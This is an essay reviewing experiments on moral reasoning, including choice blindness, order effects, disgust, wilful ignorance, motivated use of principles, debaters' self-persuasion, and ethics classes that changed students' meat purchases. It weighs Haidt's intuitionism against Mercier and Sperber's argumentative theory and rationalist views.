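Dumbfounded people keep a judgment even when they can't give a reason for it. The Swedish cognitive scientists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed that people can also give reasons for a judgment they never made. Johansson later helped run the experiment in which people rejected their own arguments.

In 2012 researchers had 160 volunteers fill in a two-page survey on a clipboard, marking how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some volunteers got general principles and others got issues in the news. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had lightly glued the statements over a second set, two of which had the opposite meaning. When a volunteer turned the page, the top layer stuck to the back of the clipboard,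 exposing the second set. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to do this monitoring now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

The researchers then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. About 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Hall and his colleagues call this failure to notice the reversal "choice blindness."

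The reasons these people gave can't have produced their original answers, which supported the opposite position. So a fluent and sincere explanation is poor evidence of what caused a judgment. This is a problem for research that relies on asking people why they judged as they did, including Kohlberg's interviews.

People may still have had reasons for their original answers. Most people can think of arguments for and against surveillance, so a person who sees her own mark beside a statement may work out what she must have been thinking. The result also doesn't fit neatly with Haidt's account, in which a strong intuition stays the same while the reasons change, because here the opinion itself changed and people didn't notice. Many of them may have had only a weak intuition on questions like these, or none.

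### Philosophers and the order of cases

Haidt expects philosophers to reason better than most people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this online in 2012, comparing more than 300 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with several hundred academics from other fields and more than a thousand other people.

Philosophers and non-philosophers judged pairs of cases, which the researchers presented in different orders. Some pairs resembled the footbridge and switch cases. Others compared harming someone with letting harm happen, or two equally careless people, only one of whom had bad luck. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the non-philosophers'.

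The researchers then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm somebody as a means to an end than as a side effect. The philosophers' answers depended on the order in which they had seen the cases. Those who had seen them in an order that encouraged judging two cases alike were less likely to accept a principle that distinguishes the two. If one of these philosophers had defended her verdicts by citing the principle, she would have been citing a belief that the verdicts had helped to produce.

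Drawing a principle from one's verdicts on cases isn't a mistake in itself. Philosophers do it deliberately, and Kumar and May regard something similar as a good kind of reasoning. But the order in which people see the cases has nothing to do with whether the principle is true. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. Order and wording affected their judgments just as much, and the same was true of philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

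The way researchers ask a question can matter as well as the order. *Moral preference reversals*, published in 2024, reports that people's moral judgments can reverse from one kind of task to another, and suggests that people sometimes construct these judgments in the moment.

Still, these experiments measure a shift in a group's answers. Many philosophers would presumably have given the same answer in either order, and we can't tell from the results what they based their judgments on.

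### Thinking about reasons first

If people only find reasons for judgments they have already made, asking them to think about reasons beforehand should not change their judgments. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tested this in three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 people, reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*.

Each person judged 48 dilemmas, 12 scenarios in four versions each. The versions differed in whether a moral norm forbade or required the action, and in whether the action did more good than harm or the reverse. The researchers told some people to follow their gut reaction. Others had to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and expected to explain themselves at the end.

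The researchers analysed the answers with a model that treats each one as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, a person goes by the consequences. If she doesn't, she goes by the moral norm with probability *N*. If she does neither, she prefers doing nothing with probability *I*. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, as in the footbridge case, the chance that she accepts the action is therefore

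*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Across all three experiments, *C* was 0.26 and *I* was 0.54 whether or not people thought about reasons. But *N* was 0.61 for people who thought about reasons and 0.56 for those who didn't. This lowers the chance of accepting the forbidden action only from about 0.41 to 0.39, and the researchers found no significant difference when they looked at these dilemmas alone. The change in *N* shows up across all four versions. It is modest, at 0.31 standard deviations, but appeared in every experiment. In the third, people who thought carefully about their intuitions, without looking for reasons, were no more sensitive to norms than people who answered intuitively. People who thought about reasons took no longer to answer than the others, so the effect probably came from what they thought about.

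This is evidence against the view that reasons are always afterthoughts, but it doesn't show that people reasoned their way to the right answer. Ng and colleagues suggest that people may have moved toward answers others approve of, since others think better of those who follow moral norms. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, because they think people without a strong opinion choose whatever is easiest to justify. If they are right, reasoning does cause some moral judgments, but people are reasoning to prepare for an audience.

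### Bad smells and harsh judgments

Other experiments tried to change people's judgments with feelings that had nothing to do with the case. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall, with Haidt and others, had people answer moral questions near a bin the researchers had sprayed with a foul smell. People who smelled it judged more harshly than people who didn't. In other versions people sat at a filthy desk, remembered something disgusting or watched a disgusting film clip, and some of them also judged more harshly.

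Haidt and Wheatley hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word, and their experiment seemed to show that the feeling came first and the reasons followed. One of their stories was about Dan, a student council representative who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Dan has done nothing wrong, but some people who had read the word in his story condemned him. When asked to say why, they gave reasons such as a suspicion that he was up to something.

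If an irrelevant feeling can do this, the reasons people give can't be the whole cause of their judgments. But the effect of disgust now looks very small. Guglielmo describes a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 50 studies and found that disgust made people's judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other person about 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even this effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out the rest. Later, several laboratories jointly repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had seemed to make people judge more harshly. They tested more than a thousand people and found no such effect.

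Haidt's explanation of dumbfounding relies on the disgust people feel about the act itself, which Royzman and colleagues measured in their third study. Students who felt more disgust at the story were more likely to condemn Julie and Mark, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive unharmed.

Haidt's model doesn't depend on the smell experiments, since an intuition needn't involve disgust. But psychologists have relied heavily on disgusting stories to test his view, and Guglielmo thinks this has made dumbfounding look more common than it is. People find it harder to justify disgust than anger, which depends more on what the offender intended. In Cushman's research on harmful acts, most people failed to explain their judgments for only one of the three distinctions he tested, and for another only 19% failed.

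### Ordinary judgments

To get these results, researchers had to separate judgments from the reasons that usually go with them, by writing a story about incest without the usual harm or by swapping the words on a survey. Outside the laboratory nobody does this, and Ana may give the same good reason for condemning Tom whether or not that reason led her to the judgment.

The experiments show that people sometimes misidentify the causes of their moral judgments, and that some people keep a judgment they can give no reason for. We can't tell from them how common either is. The finding that 18% of people can't think of a reason for condemning Julie and Mark comes from a story that psychologists chose because reasons for condemning it are hard to find. A survey of everyday judgments would probably find a lower figure, but nobody has done one that tests whether each judgment depends on the reason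 given.

Cushman's experiment about Jenny the welder comes closest to testing whether people judge for the reasons they give. People's judgments of Jenny depended on what she wanted and believed, and people also tend to mention intentions and beliefs when they explain why they blame somebody. So in a fairly ordinary case, people's judgments do depend on the facts they would give as reasons. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether they consciously considered those facts before judging her.

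## Do people reason one-sidedly about moral questions?

Ana may condemn Tom for exactly the reason she gives, yet she might excuse Mira for doing the same thing. So even when people's judgments depend on their reasons, they may look for those reasons unfairly. Haidt, Mercier and Sperber all think they do. Mercier and Sperber add that people judge other people's reasons more fairly than they look for their own, and their theory depends on this.

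### Finding an excuse

The students in Melvin Snyder's experiment who avoided the person in leg braces by choosing the other film may not have been lying, since any one of them could have preferred slapstick. The bias shows up only in the group, whose choice of film depended on where the person in braces was sitting. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* describes a similar experiment in which men chose between two sports magazines, one of which had a swimsuit issue. The men said coverage mattered most when that magazine covered more sports, and that feature articles mattered most when it had more of them.

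People can also protect a selfish choice by not finding out what it does to others. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment in which one player chose how much money he and a stranger would get. Option A always paid him a dollar more than option B, but the stranger's payment depended on which of two games a coin toss had selected:

| | Player / stranger, if their interests conflict | Player / stranger, if their interests agree |
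|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When players knew that their interests conflicted with a stranger's, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. In another version, players didn't know whether their interests conflicted but could find out by clicking a button. About 44% didn't click. Among the players in this version whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 37% chose B.

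Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled out the possibility that players just couldn't be bothered to click. They gave each player two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Opening either took the same effort, and players collected their money in a way that kept their choices secret even from the researchers. The share choosing B fell from 78% to 22%. Just over half the players opened the folder that hid the payments, and all of them took the extra dollar. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made choices, but many other experiments have found the same thing. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided the information, and that people behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when researchers told them the consequences.

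Some players stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that rates of ignorance range from 16% to 73% across studies and fall sharply when players see the information by default. Some players may not be paying attention, and a few seem to avoid the information so that they won't be tempted to be less generous. But laziness doesn't easily explain why people often do look when the answer can't oblige them to give anything up.

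Players in these games avoid learning a fact that would make it harder to defend what they want to do, but they don't argue for anything. In Larson and Capra's version, they had nobody to persuade, since nobody could learn what they had chosen. So these experiments test self-interest and the wish to think well of oneself. Mercier and Sperber could say that players are following a habit from ordinary life, where others do ask for explanations. That may be true, but if the habit appears both with and without an audience, we can't learn from these games whether it evolved because of audiences.

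### Jefferson's reasons

Mercier and Sperber's main historical example of this kind of reasoning is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal and owned nearly two hundred people. In his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he argued against freeing slaves without sending them away, because he feared a race war that would wipe out one side or the other. He added a list of supposed defects in black people's bodies and minds. He wrote that they seemed to need less sleep, since they would sit up until midnight for the slightest amusement, but also that they were disposed to sleep, since they dozed off when they had nothing to do. Jefferson was one of the best-read men in America, but his learning seems to have helped him find reasons and not to have helped him notice that they were bad.

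We can be fairly sure that Jefferson had slaves before he had a theory of race, because he inherited them with his plantation. It is less clear whom the theory was for. It allowed him to keep his slaves and wealth, which suggests self-interest. But the book began as answers to a French diplomat's questions, and Jefferson admired French Enlightenment thinkers, some of whom had denounced slavery. He may well have been trying to persuade them, or to persuade himself that he could face them.

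Benjamin Franklin freed his slaves during his lifetime, and George Washington freed his in his will. Mercier and Sperber think these men couldn't justify owning people, just as the students in Snyder's experiment couldn't justify moving away when both films were the same. Franklin is the better example, since Washington kept his slaves until he died. But excuses like Jefferson's were common, and both men could have borrowed one. It seems more likely that they knew the excuses and found them unconvincing. If so, they judged arguments against their own interest, which is the kind of example Mercier and Sperber most need.

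### Changing the principle to fit the victim

People also defend moral judgments by appealing to general principles, which are supposed to apply no matter who is involved. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people choose principles to suit the case. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm one person for a greater good. Of these students, 87% said race shouldn't matter, and 87% said the same about nationality.

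They then gave 88 other students a version of the footbridge case in which pushing the man saves 100 people on a bus. For half of them, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the push and general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to allow an innocent person's death to save a larger number. Liberal students agreed more with sacrificing one to save many when the man was Chip. Students who were more conservative gave about the same answers either way.

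The researchers found the same pattern when they gave 176 people a case about throwing an injured man off a sinking lifeboat and changed only the man's name. They asked some of these people whether their answers would have been different if the man had been of another race, and 92% said no.

Conservatives did something similar when the subject was the Iraq War. Another 144 students read about an attack that the military leaders knew might kill innocent civilians. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths when an American attack killed Iraqi civilians than when an Iraqi attack killed American civilians. This time, liberals' answers didn't reliably differ.

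Uhlmann and colleagues tested whether liberals might be applying a principle, that past injustice makes it worse to sacrifice a black man, and not bending one. They gave 38 students both the Tyrone and the Chip versions, one after the other. As before, liberals' answers depended on which name they saw first. But everyone's answers to the second version almost exactly matched their answers to the first (a correlation of 0.98), and liberals who began by approving of the sacrifice of Chip went on to approve of the sacrifice of Tyrone. Every student also said that race shouldn't count. So the liberals weren't relying on a principle about race.

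Campbell and Kumar describe this pressure to treat like cases alike, which limits how far people can bend a principle. People can pick whichever principle suits the first case, but they find it hard to drop it for a second case that they can see is the same. Outside the laboratory, the second case may come a year later, when nobody remembers what they said about the first.

In a final experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or words about diversity. Those who had seen patriotic words then accepted Iraqi civilian deaths more readily (4.17 versus 3.59 on a seven-point scale). Uhlmann and colleagues consider this especially convincing evidence for Haidt's model because they created the preference themselves. It is probably their weakest result, since it was barely statistically significant and other laboratories have often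 failed to replicate similar experiments.

These studies test whether people's preferred verdict affects which principle they choose. No participant stood to gain money or had to convince anyone. The results support Haidt's view of how people reason, but they provide little evidence about what reasoning is for.

### Arguing for a side chosen at random

To test whether trying to persuade makes people one-sided, researchers have to give people somebody to persuade and keep everything else the same. Debating competitions come close to this, because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The motions covered topics such as freedom of movement in the European Union and the regulation of large technology companies.

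Debaters learned their motion and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, each of which would help one side if it were. They also asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and how to divide some money between a neutral charity and one that one side of the motion would favour. The researchers paid for accurate answers to the first two questions, so debaters had a reason to say what they really thought. The researchers asked again after the debate.

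| Measure | Gap between the two sides after preparing | Gap after debating |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7 percentage points | about 5 points |
| Confidence that its proposers win in other rooms | 6 percentage points | about 8 points |
| Money for a charity favouring the motion (nine steps) | 0.1 of a step | about a quarter of a step |

At the start of the competition, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparing to argue, their beliefs differed, and on two of the three measures this preparation separated debaters more than their own politics did. The two sides' beliefs didn't converge after an hour of listening to good opponents, although debaters learned more arguments for the other side. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no significant difference. More experienced debaters were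 less biased about facts but just as overconfident in their side.

People may deceive themselves because believing what they say helps them persuade others. The debaters whose own beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores. In an earlier laboratory experiment by two of the researchers, described in Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), people became more confident that they had done well on a test after learning that they could earn money by convincing others of it. Confident people were also more persuasive.

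Unlike the studies of films, money games and trolleys, these two experiments test persuasion as a purpose, and both results are what Mercier and Sperber would expect. However, the effect among the debaters was modest, at about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and it was weakest for the donations, which come closest to a moral attitude. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters worked harder to find arguments for their own side and then apparently failed to allow for this, which may explain part of the effect. Any task that made people look at one side first might have the same effect, even without an audience.

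Moral arguments may affect the person who makes them more than practical arguments do. In *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues compared people who used moral arguments for a view they already held with people who used practical ones. In one of their studies, with 218 people, those who appealed more to values such as fairness, loyalty or purity tended to end up with more extreme views. So Ana may come to think worse of Tom if she tells Ben that Tom was disloyal than if she tells Ben that the budget is now in a mess.

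### Judging other people's arguments

If people were equally one-sided about the arguments they hear, they wouldn't gain much from listening. The best-known evidence that they are comes from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They had 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, read about two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study found that it did and the other that it didn't. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it.

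Lord and his colleagues varied which research method was paired with which result. Students on each side thought the study supporting their view was better done and more convincing, and they found fault with the other, whichever method it used. At the end, students on both sides said they had become more sure of their original opinion.

That last result has not held up well. The students had reported how much they thought their opinions had changed, and later researchers who measured opinions directly found much less hardening. The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found that supporters and opponents both moved slightly toward whatever evidence they read. The unequal ratings have held up better. Peter Ditto, one of Uhlmann's co-authors, and his colleagues later pooled 51 experiments in which people judged otherwise identical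 information that favoured either their own political side or the other. Liberals and conservatives both rated it more highly when it favoured their side, and they did so about equally.

People are also one-sided when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The argument "everything that kills an innocent person is wrong; abortion is wrong; therefore abortion kills an innocent person" is invalid, because things can be wrong for other reasons. Vladimíra Čavojová and her colleagues gave people arguments about abortion and asked only whether the conclusions followed. People tended to accept invalid arguments for conclusions they agreed with and to reject valid arguments for conclusions they didn't. Anup Gampa and colleagues found the same with political arguments, where liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flaws in the other side's arguments.

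Matthew Stanley and colleagues studied moral decisions more directly in 2018. People chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first decision whatever they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

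Stanley's team attributes this partly to motivated reasoning, but the experiment can't distinguish that from people choosing the side whose reasons they already found stronger. This is because the participants chose their own side, whereas the debaters were assigned theirs. Suppose Ana thinks about a dilemma, finds the reasons for one option stronger and chooses it for that reason. When a psychologist later shows her the same reasons, she will rate them higher. Her ratings would look the same if she had chosen on a whim and was now defending the choice.

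### A wish or an earlier belief?

The same objection applies to most of the evidence on how people judge arguments, and Jonathan Baron and John Jost have raised it against the experiments that Ditto pooled. Someone who already has grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, whether or not she wants the belief to be true, just as you should suspect a thermometer that reads 60 degrees when you take your temperature.

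Suppose Ana is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben is only 20% sure. Neither cares whether it does. Both know that half of all studies are sound and get the right answer 90% of the time, and that the other half are bad and get it right only 50% of the time. They then read that a study found that the death penalty deters murder.

If the study is sound, Ana expects this result with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is bad, she expects it with probability 0.5. So she should give the study a 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) chance of being sound, or about 60%. For Ben, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.5, so he should give it about 34%. If the study had found no deterrence, Ana should have given it about 34% and Ben about 60%.

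Now suppose that Carla has no idea whether the death penalty works but badly wants it to. A reader with no opinion and no preference would give either study a 50% chance of being sound. Carla gives the study with the result she wants a 60% chance and the other a 34% chance. Someone who saw only these ratings couldn't tell whether they were Carla's or Ana's.

The example also shows that people can rate an argument harshly and still learn from it. Ben thinks the study is probably bad, but he should still raise his belief in deterrence from 20% to about 37%. If he then reads a similar study with the opposite result, he should go back to 20%. So in this simple case, prior belief explains why students rated the two studies differently, but not why they would become more extreme after reading both. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing that shift to more extreme views.

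The objection also seems to apply to the logic problems. Whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether it is true, but people confuse the two even when they have no stake in the answer. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. One of the believable conclusions was that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which hardly anybody strongly hopes is true. So people may misjudge arguments about abortion because they use a conclusion's plausibility as a shortcut, not because they want it to be true.

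### Experiments that separate the two

The economist Michael Thaler held prior belief constant in an experiment. He asked Americans factual questions with political implications, such as how crime had changed under a particular president. Participants gave the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Each then got a message saying that the real answer was higher, or that it was lower, and judged how likely its source was to be truthful. Since participants thought the two equally likely, neither message should have made them trust the source more. They still trusted messages more when they favoured their own party. Prior belief can't easily explain this, so a wish to be right about politics, or to have one's side look good, seems to affect how people judge what others tell them.

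The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues made a stronger claim, that people who are better at reasoning are also more biased. They showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of those who used the cream improved, against 84% of the rest, but the largest number makes it look as though the cream works. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see that it doesn't.

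Other people saw the same kind of table, presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was largest among people who were best with numbers. Kahan concluded that these people use their ability selectively, to protect the beliefs of their political group. Under this account, known as motivated numeracy, Jefferson would be a typical case.

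Other researchers have mostly failed to find it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four published studies that didn't, plus a fifth from 2023 that addressed criticisms of the earlier replications and still didn't find it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, measured people's beliefs about political questions, gave them evidence of known reliability, and compared their new beliefs with what the evidence justified. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking came closer to the justified beliefs, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. In later experiments, the same researchers accounted for people's existing beliefs about the facts. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but the effect was no larger in the better thinkers.

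So wishes do affect how people judge arguments, but prior beliefs probably explain much of what the older experiments attributed to wishes. This mostly fits Mercier and Sperber's account. A listener who doubts surprising claims is being vigilant, as they say she should be, and she can still learn from a good argument. The finding is less encouraging for anyone trying to change a mistaken moral view, since the people who most need to hear an argument will be the most suspicious of it. These experiments mostly concern facts, and when people disagree about a principle, there may be no equivalent of the true crime rate to check their answers against.

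### Having to answer to somebody

Some situations make people more even-handed. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked students what they thought about issues such as affirmative action and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to be anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know. Students who knew the other person's views shifted their answers towards those views and didn't think any harder, while those who didn't know gave more complex answers that considered both sides.

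How one-sidedly people reason also depends on when they learn that they will have to justify their opinion. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who had committed themselves to an opinion before having to justify it mostly thought of more arguments in its favour. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed person whose views they don't know, who wants accuracy and who has a legitimate reason to ask. This fits their earlier finding that participants who expected to explain themselves kept their anger out of their verdicts.

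These results fit both Haidt's account and Mercier and Sperber's. Haidt takes them to show how much people care about what others think, and he stresses that the favourable conditions seldom occur together. Ana usually knows roughly what Ben thinks, and has usually made up her mind before he asks. Mercier and Sperber can say that Ana looks for objections when she can't guess which ones she will face, as a good arguer should. Neither account leaves much room for people who reason fairly for its own sake. The experiments don't rule such people out, though, because researchers compared groups, and a few people in the anonymous group may have been even-handed anyway.

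The results do show that people can consider both sides. If Ana hasn't formed a view when the head of department tells her that an outside mediator will ask her about Tom, she will probably think of what Tom might say for himself. If she has already told Ben that Tom is a thief, she is more likely to look for further evidence of theft before the meeting.

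## Do arguments change moral judgments and behaviour?

Suppose Ben stops asking Ana for her reasons and gives her a good argument that Tom did nothing wrong. Haidt expects this to achieve little if her first reaction was strong. Mercier and Sperber expect her to take a strong argument more seriously than a weak one, whoever gives it to her. Rationalists agree and think she can also keep considering the argument by herself, so she might change her mind a week later and start treating Tom differently.

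Researchers have tested these expectations by giving some people an argument and others a worse one or none, and comparing what they think or do afterwards.

### Two minutes with a good argument

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested this with a story much like the one about Julie and Mark. People then read either a strong or a weak argument that the pair had done nothing wrong, and some had more time to think about it. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had the extra time. This is what rationalists would predict. Haidt accepts that people can reason their way to a judgment, but he expects them to do so when their intuition is weak, and most people's intuition about incest is strong.

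Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. In a preregistered study, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022) gave Czech students the same kind of story and argument, with either no time to reflect or two minutes. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any difference. Among another 717, the strong argument did only very slightly better, and time to think didn't increase its advantage. The original researchers had also found that people who first worked on a test of reflective thinking became more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists two failed replications of that finding.

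Haidt predicted the Czech results better than the rationalists did. Mercier and Sperber can point out that they had already named incest as a subject on which people are unusually stubborn. Rationalists can reasonably say that nobody should expect two minutes of thought to undo a belief held since childhood, but that also means the original result was never good evidence for their view.

### One case against a principle

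Most people strongly agree that in life-or-death situations you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Almost everybody also thinks it is wrong to take one person's organs to save five dying patients. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether people would agree less with the principle just after thinking about the organ case.

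In the study, 195 people judged six short stories online, and for about half of them the last story was the one about the organs. Everyone then marked how far they agreed with the principle on a line without numbers, which made their answers hard to remember. About six hours later, 67 of them came back, judged some other stories and marked the line again. Among those who returned, a randomly chosen person who had read about the organs would have agreed less with the principle than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 71% of the time straight after the stories, and about 66% of the time six hours later.

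People who had only wanted to look consistent, or whom the story had upset only briefly, would probably have gone back to their old answers by the follow-up six hours later. However, six hours is a short delay, and two thirds of the participants did not return.

These people noticed, without being given an argument, that one of their own judgments conflicted with a principle. This is the consistency reasoning that Campbell and Kumar describe, so the result supports the rationalists. But people kept their intuition about the organs and weakened the principle to fit it. Haidt can easily accept this, because he thinks intuitions are stronger than the principles people state. The participants may also never have meant "whatever is necessary" literally, and only noticed how much it covered when they read an example. Mercier and Sperber's theory explains least about this experiment, since they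 regard what people work out without an opponent as a side effect of an ability that evolved for argument.

### A class on eating meat

A university class gives people more time with an argument than a laboratory study does, and researchers can sometimes find out what the students do afterwards. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Its co-author Peter Singer devised the drowning child argument.

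For one week in 2017, about half of the discussion groups read James Rachels's argument against eating meat. The others read an essay by Singer arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group then discussed its reading for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, who presented both sides. Students could also watch a short film on their topic, and the film on meat contained footage from factory farms.

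About a week later, the researchers asked the students for their opinions in a questionnaire. They also obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards. The students didn't know that anyone would look at these records, so they had no reason to choose their food to please the researchers.

The three philosophers all expected the class to change opinions about meat, but they disagreed about whether it would change what students bought. Cokelet and Singer had taught the subject before and predicted that students would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had spent years studying how ethics professors behave, predicted no detectable difference. The table shows the results of this experiment and a second one in 2019. Purchases under $4.99 were mostly snacks and drinks, so the larger ones are more informative.

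| | Meat class, 2017 | Charity class, 2017 | Meat class, 2019 | No class, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% (after) | 29% (after) | 37% → 54% | – |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | 52% → 45% | 52% → 52% | 51% → 42% | No change |
| All purchases that contained meat | 28% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 30% → 23% | No change |

Schwitzgebel was wrong about the purchases. In the first experiment, students who had discussed meat bought about an eighth fewer meat meals. We can't tell from this whether most cut down a little or a few gave up meat altogether. The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks.

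One test in the first experiment found no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had just added attractive vegan dishes to its menu. Only a third of the vouchers were used, and 10% of the students who used one bought a meal without meat, whichever topic they had discussed. The researchers had planned this test in advance, but they got the card records later and had to decide then how to analyse them. The second experiment was therefore important, because they registered its main tests beforehand.

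Singer's own essay was less effective. On a scale from −3 to +3, students who had read and discussed it averaged −0.33 when asked whether they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries, while those who had discussed meat averaged 0.04. The researchers suggest that students may have resented the challenge, or that they now understood better how much they would have to give up. Both explanations fit Haidt's view but might surprise a rationalist, since many philosophers find the argument about charity at least as strong as the one about meat.

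### The argument, the film and the teacher

The first experiment couldn't show whether the argument had convinced students, the film had upset them or their teachers had influenced them. The teaching assistants who taught the sessions on meat were all vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% in one assistant's groups to 59% in another's, which Haidt could explain as students agreeing with a teacher they liked. Students who had watched the whole film were more likely to agree than those who had watched none of it (54% against 38%), but they may have chosen to watch it because they already had doubts about meat. Even among students who skipped the films, 38% of those in the meat groups agreed, compared with 27% in the charity groups.

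The three philosophers had disagreed about whether the class would affect behaviour, and afterwards they could not say whether argument or emotion had changed what students did. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate the two. In the autumn of 2019, 730 students read Rachels's argument and discussed it in groups with teaching assistants, some of whom ate meat this time. About half of the groups watched the film first. The others saw no film, and their assistants tried to keep the discussion as unemotional as they could.

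The researchers expected the film to make the effect larger, but it made no detectable difference to students' opinions or to how many anonymously promised to avoid factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours. Overall, 39% made the promise. Purchases of meat fell, perhaps by more among students who had seen the film, but the researchers had purchase records for only 113 students, too few to tell whether the two groups differed.

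So students didn't need to see a factory farm to change their opinion. An intuitionist can reply that Rachels's argument is about animals in pain, and that a reader can feel sorry for a hen without seeing a picture of one. But the hen's suffering is also the reason Rachels gives, so a student who feels sorry for her may be responding to his argument. To tell whether students saw a reason or only had a feeling, researchers could check, as we did with Ben, whether their judgment changes when the reason no longer holds. Suppose the students learned that the campus restaurant bought its chicken from a farm where the birds lived well. Those convinced by the argument should object less to eating there, while those who had merely come to feel uneasy about chicken might still avoid it.

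Mercier and Sperber would predict the change in opinion, since the students were listening to an argument and could raise objections to it. Rationalists would predict the changes in both opinion and behaviour. Haidt would predict neither if the students had felt strongly about eating meat, but the researchers chose the topic partly because students' opinions about it varied widely and were probably unstable. His model allows arguments to have more effect on people with unstable opinions.

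### People who discuss ethics for a living

Schwitzgebel expected no change in purchases because his earlier research with the philosopher Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors. The measures included giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, being rude at conferences, stealing library books and, for professors in 1930s Germany, joining the Nazi party. Philosophy professors were also much more likely than other professors to say eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often.

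*Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* counts this research as support for Haidt. He would certainly have predicted the results, and so could Mercier and Sperber, who think that people who reason alone mostly find reasons for what they already do. Rationalists who share Kohlberg's hope that better moral reasoning makes people behave better did not predict them. The results are less of a problem for the narrower rationalist claim that reasoning changes judgments, because the philosophers did judge meat-eating differently from their colleagues, even if they ate no differently.

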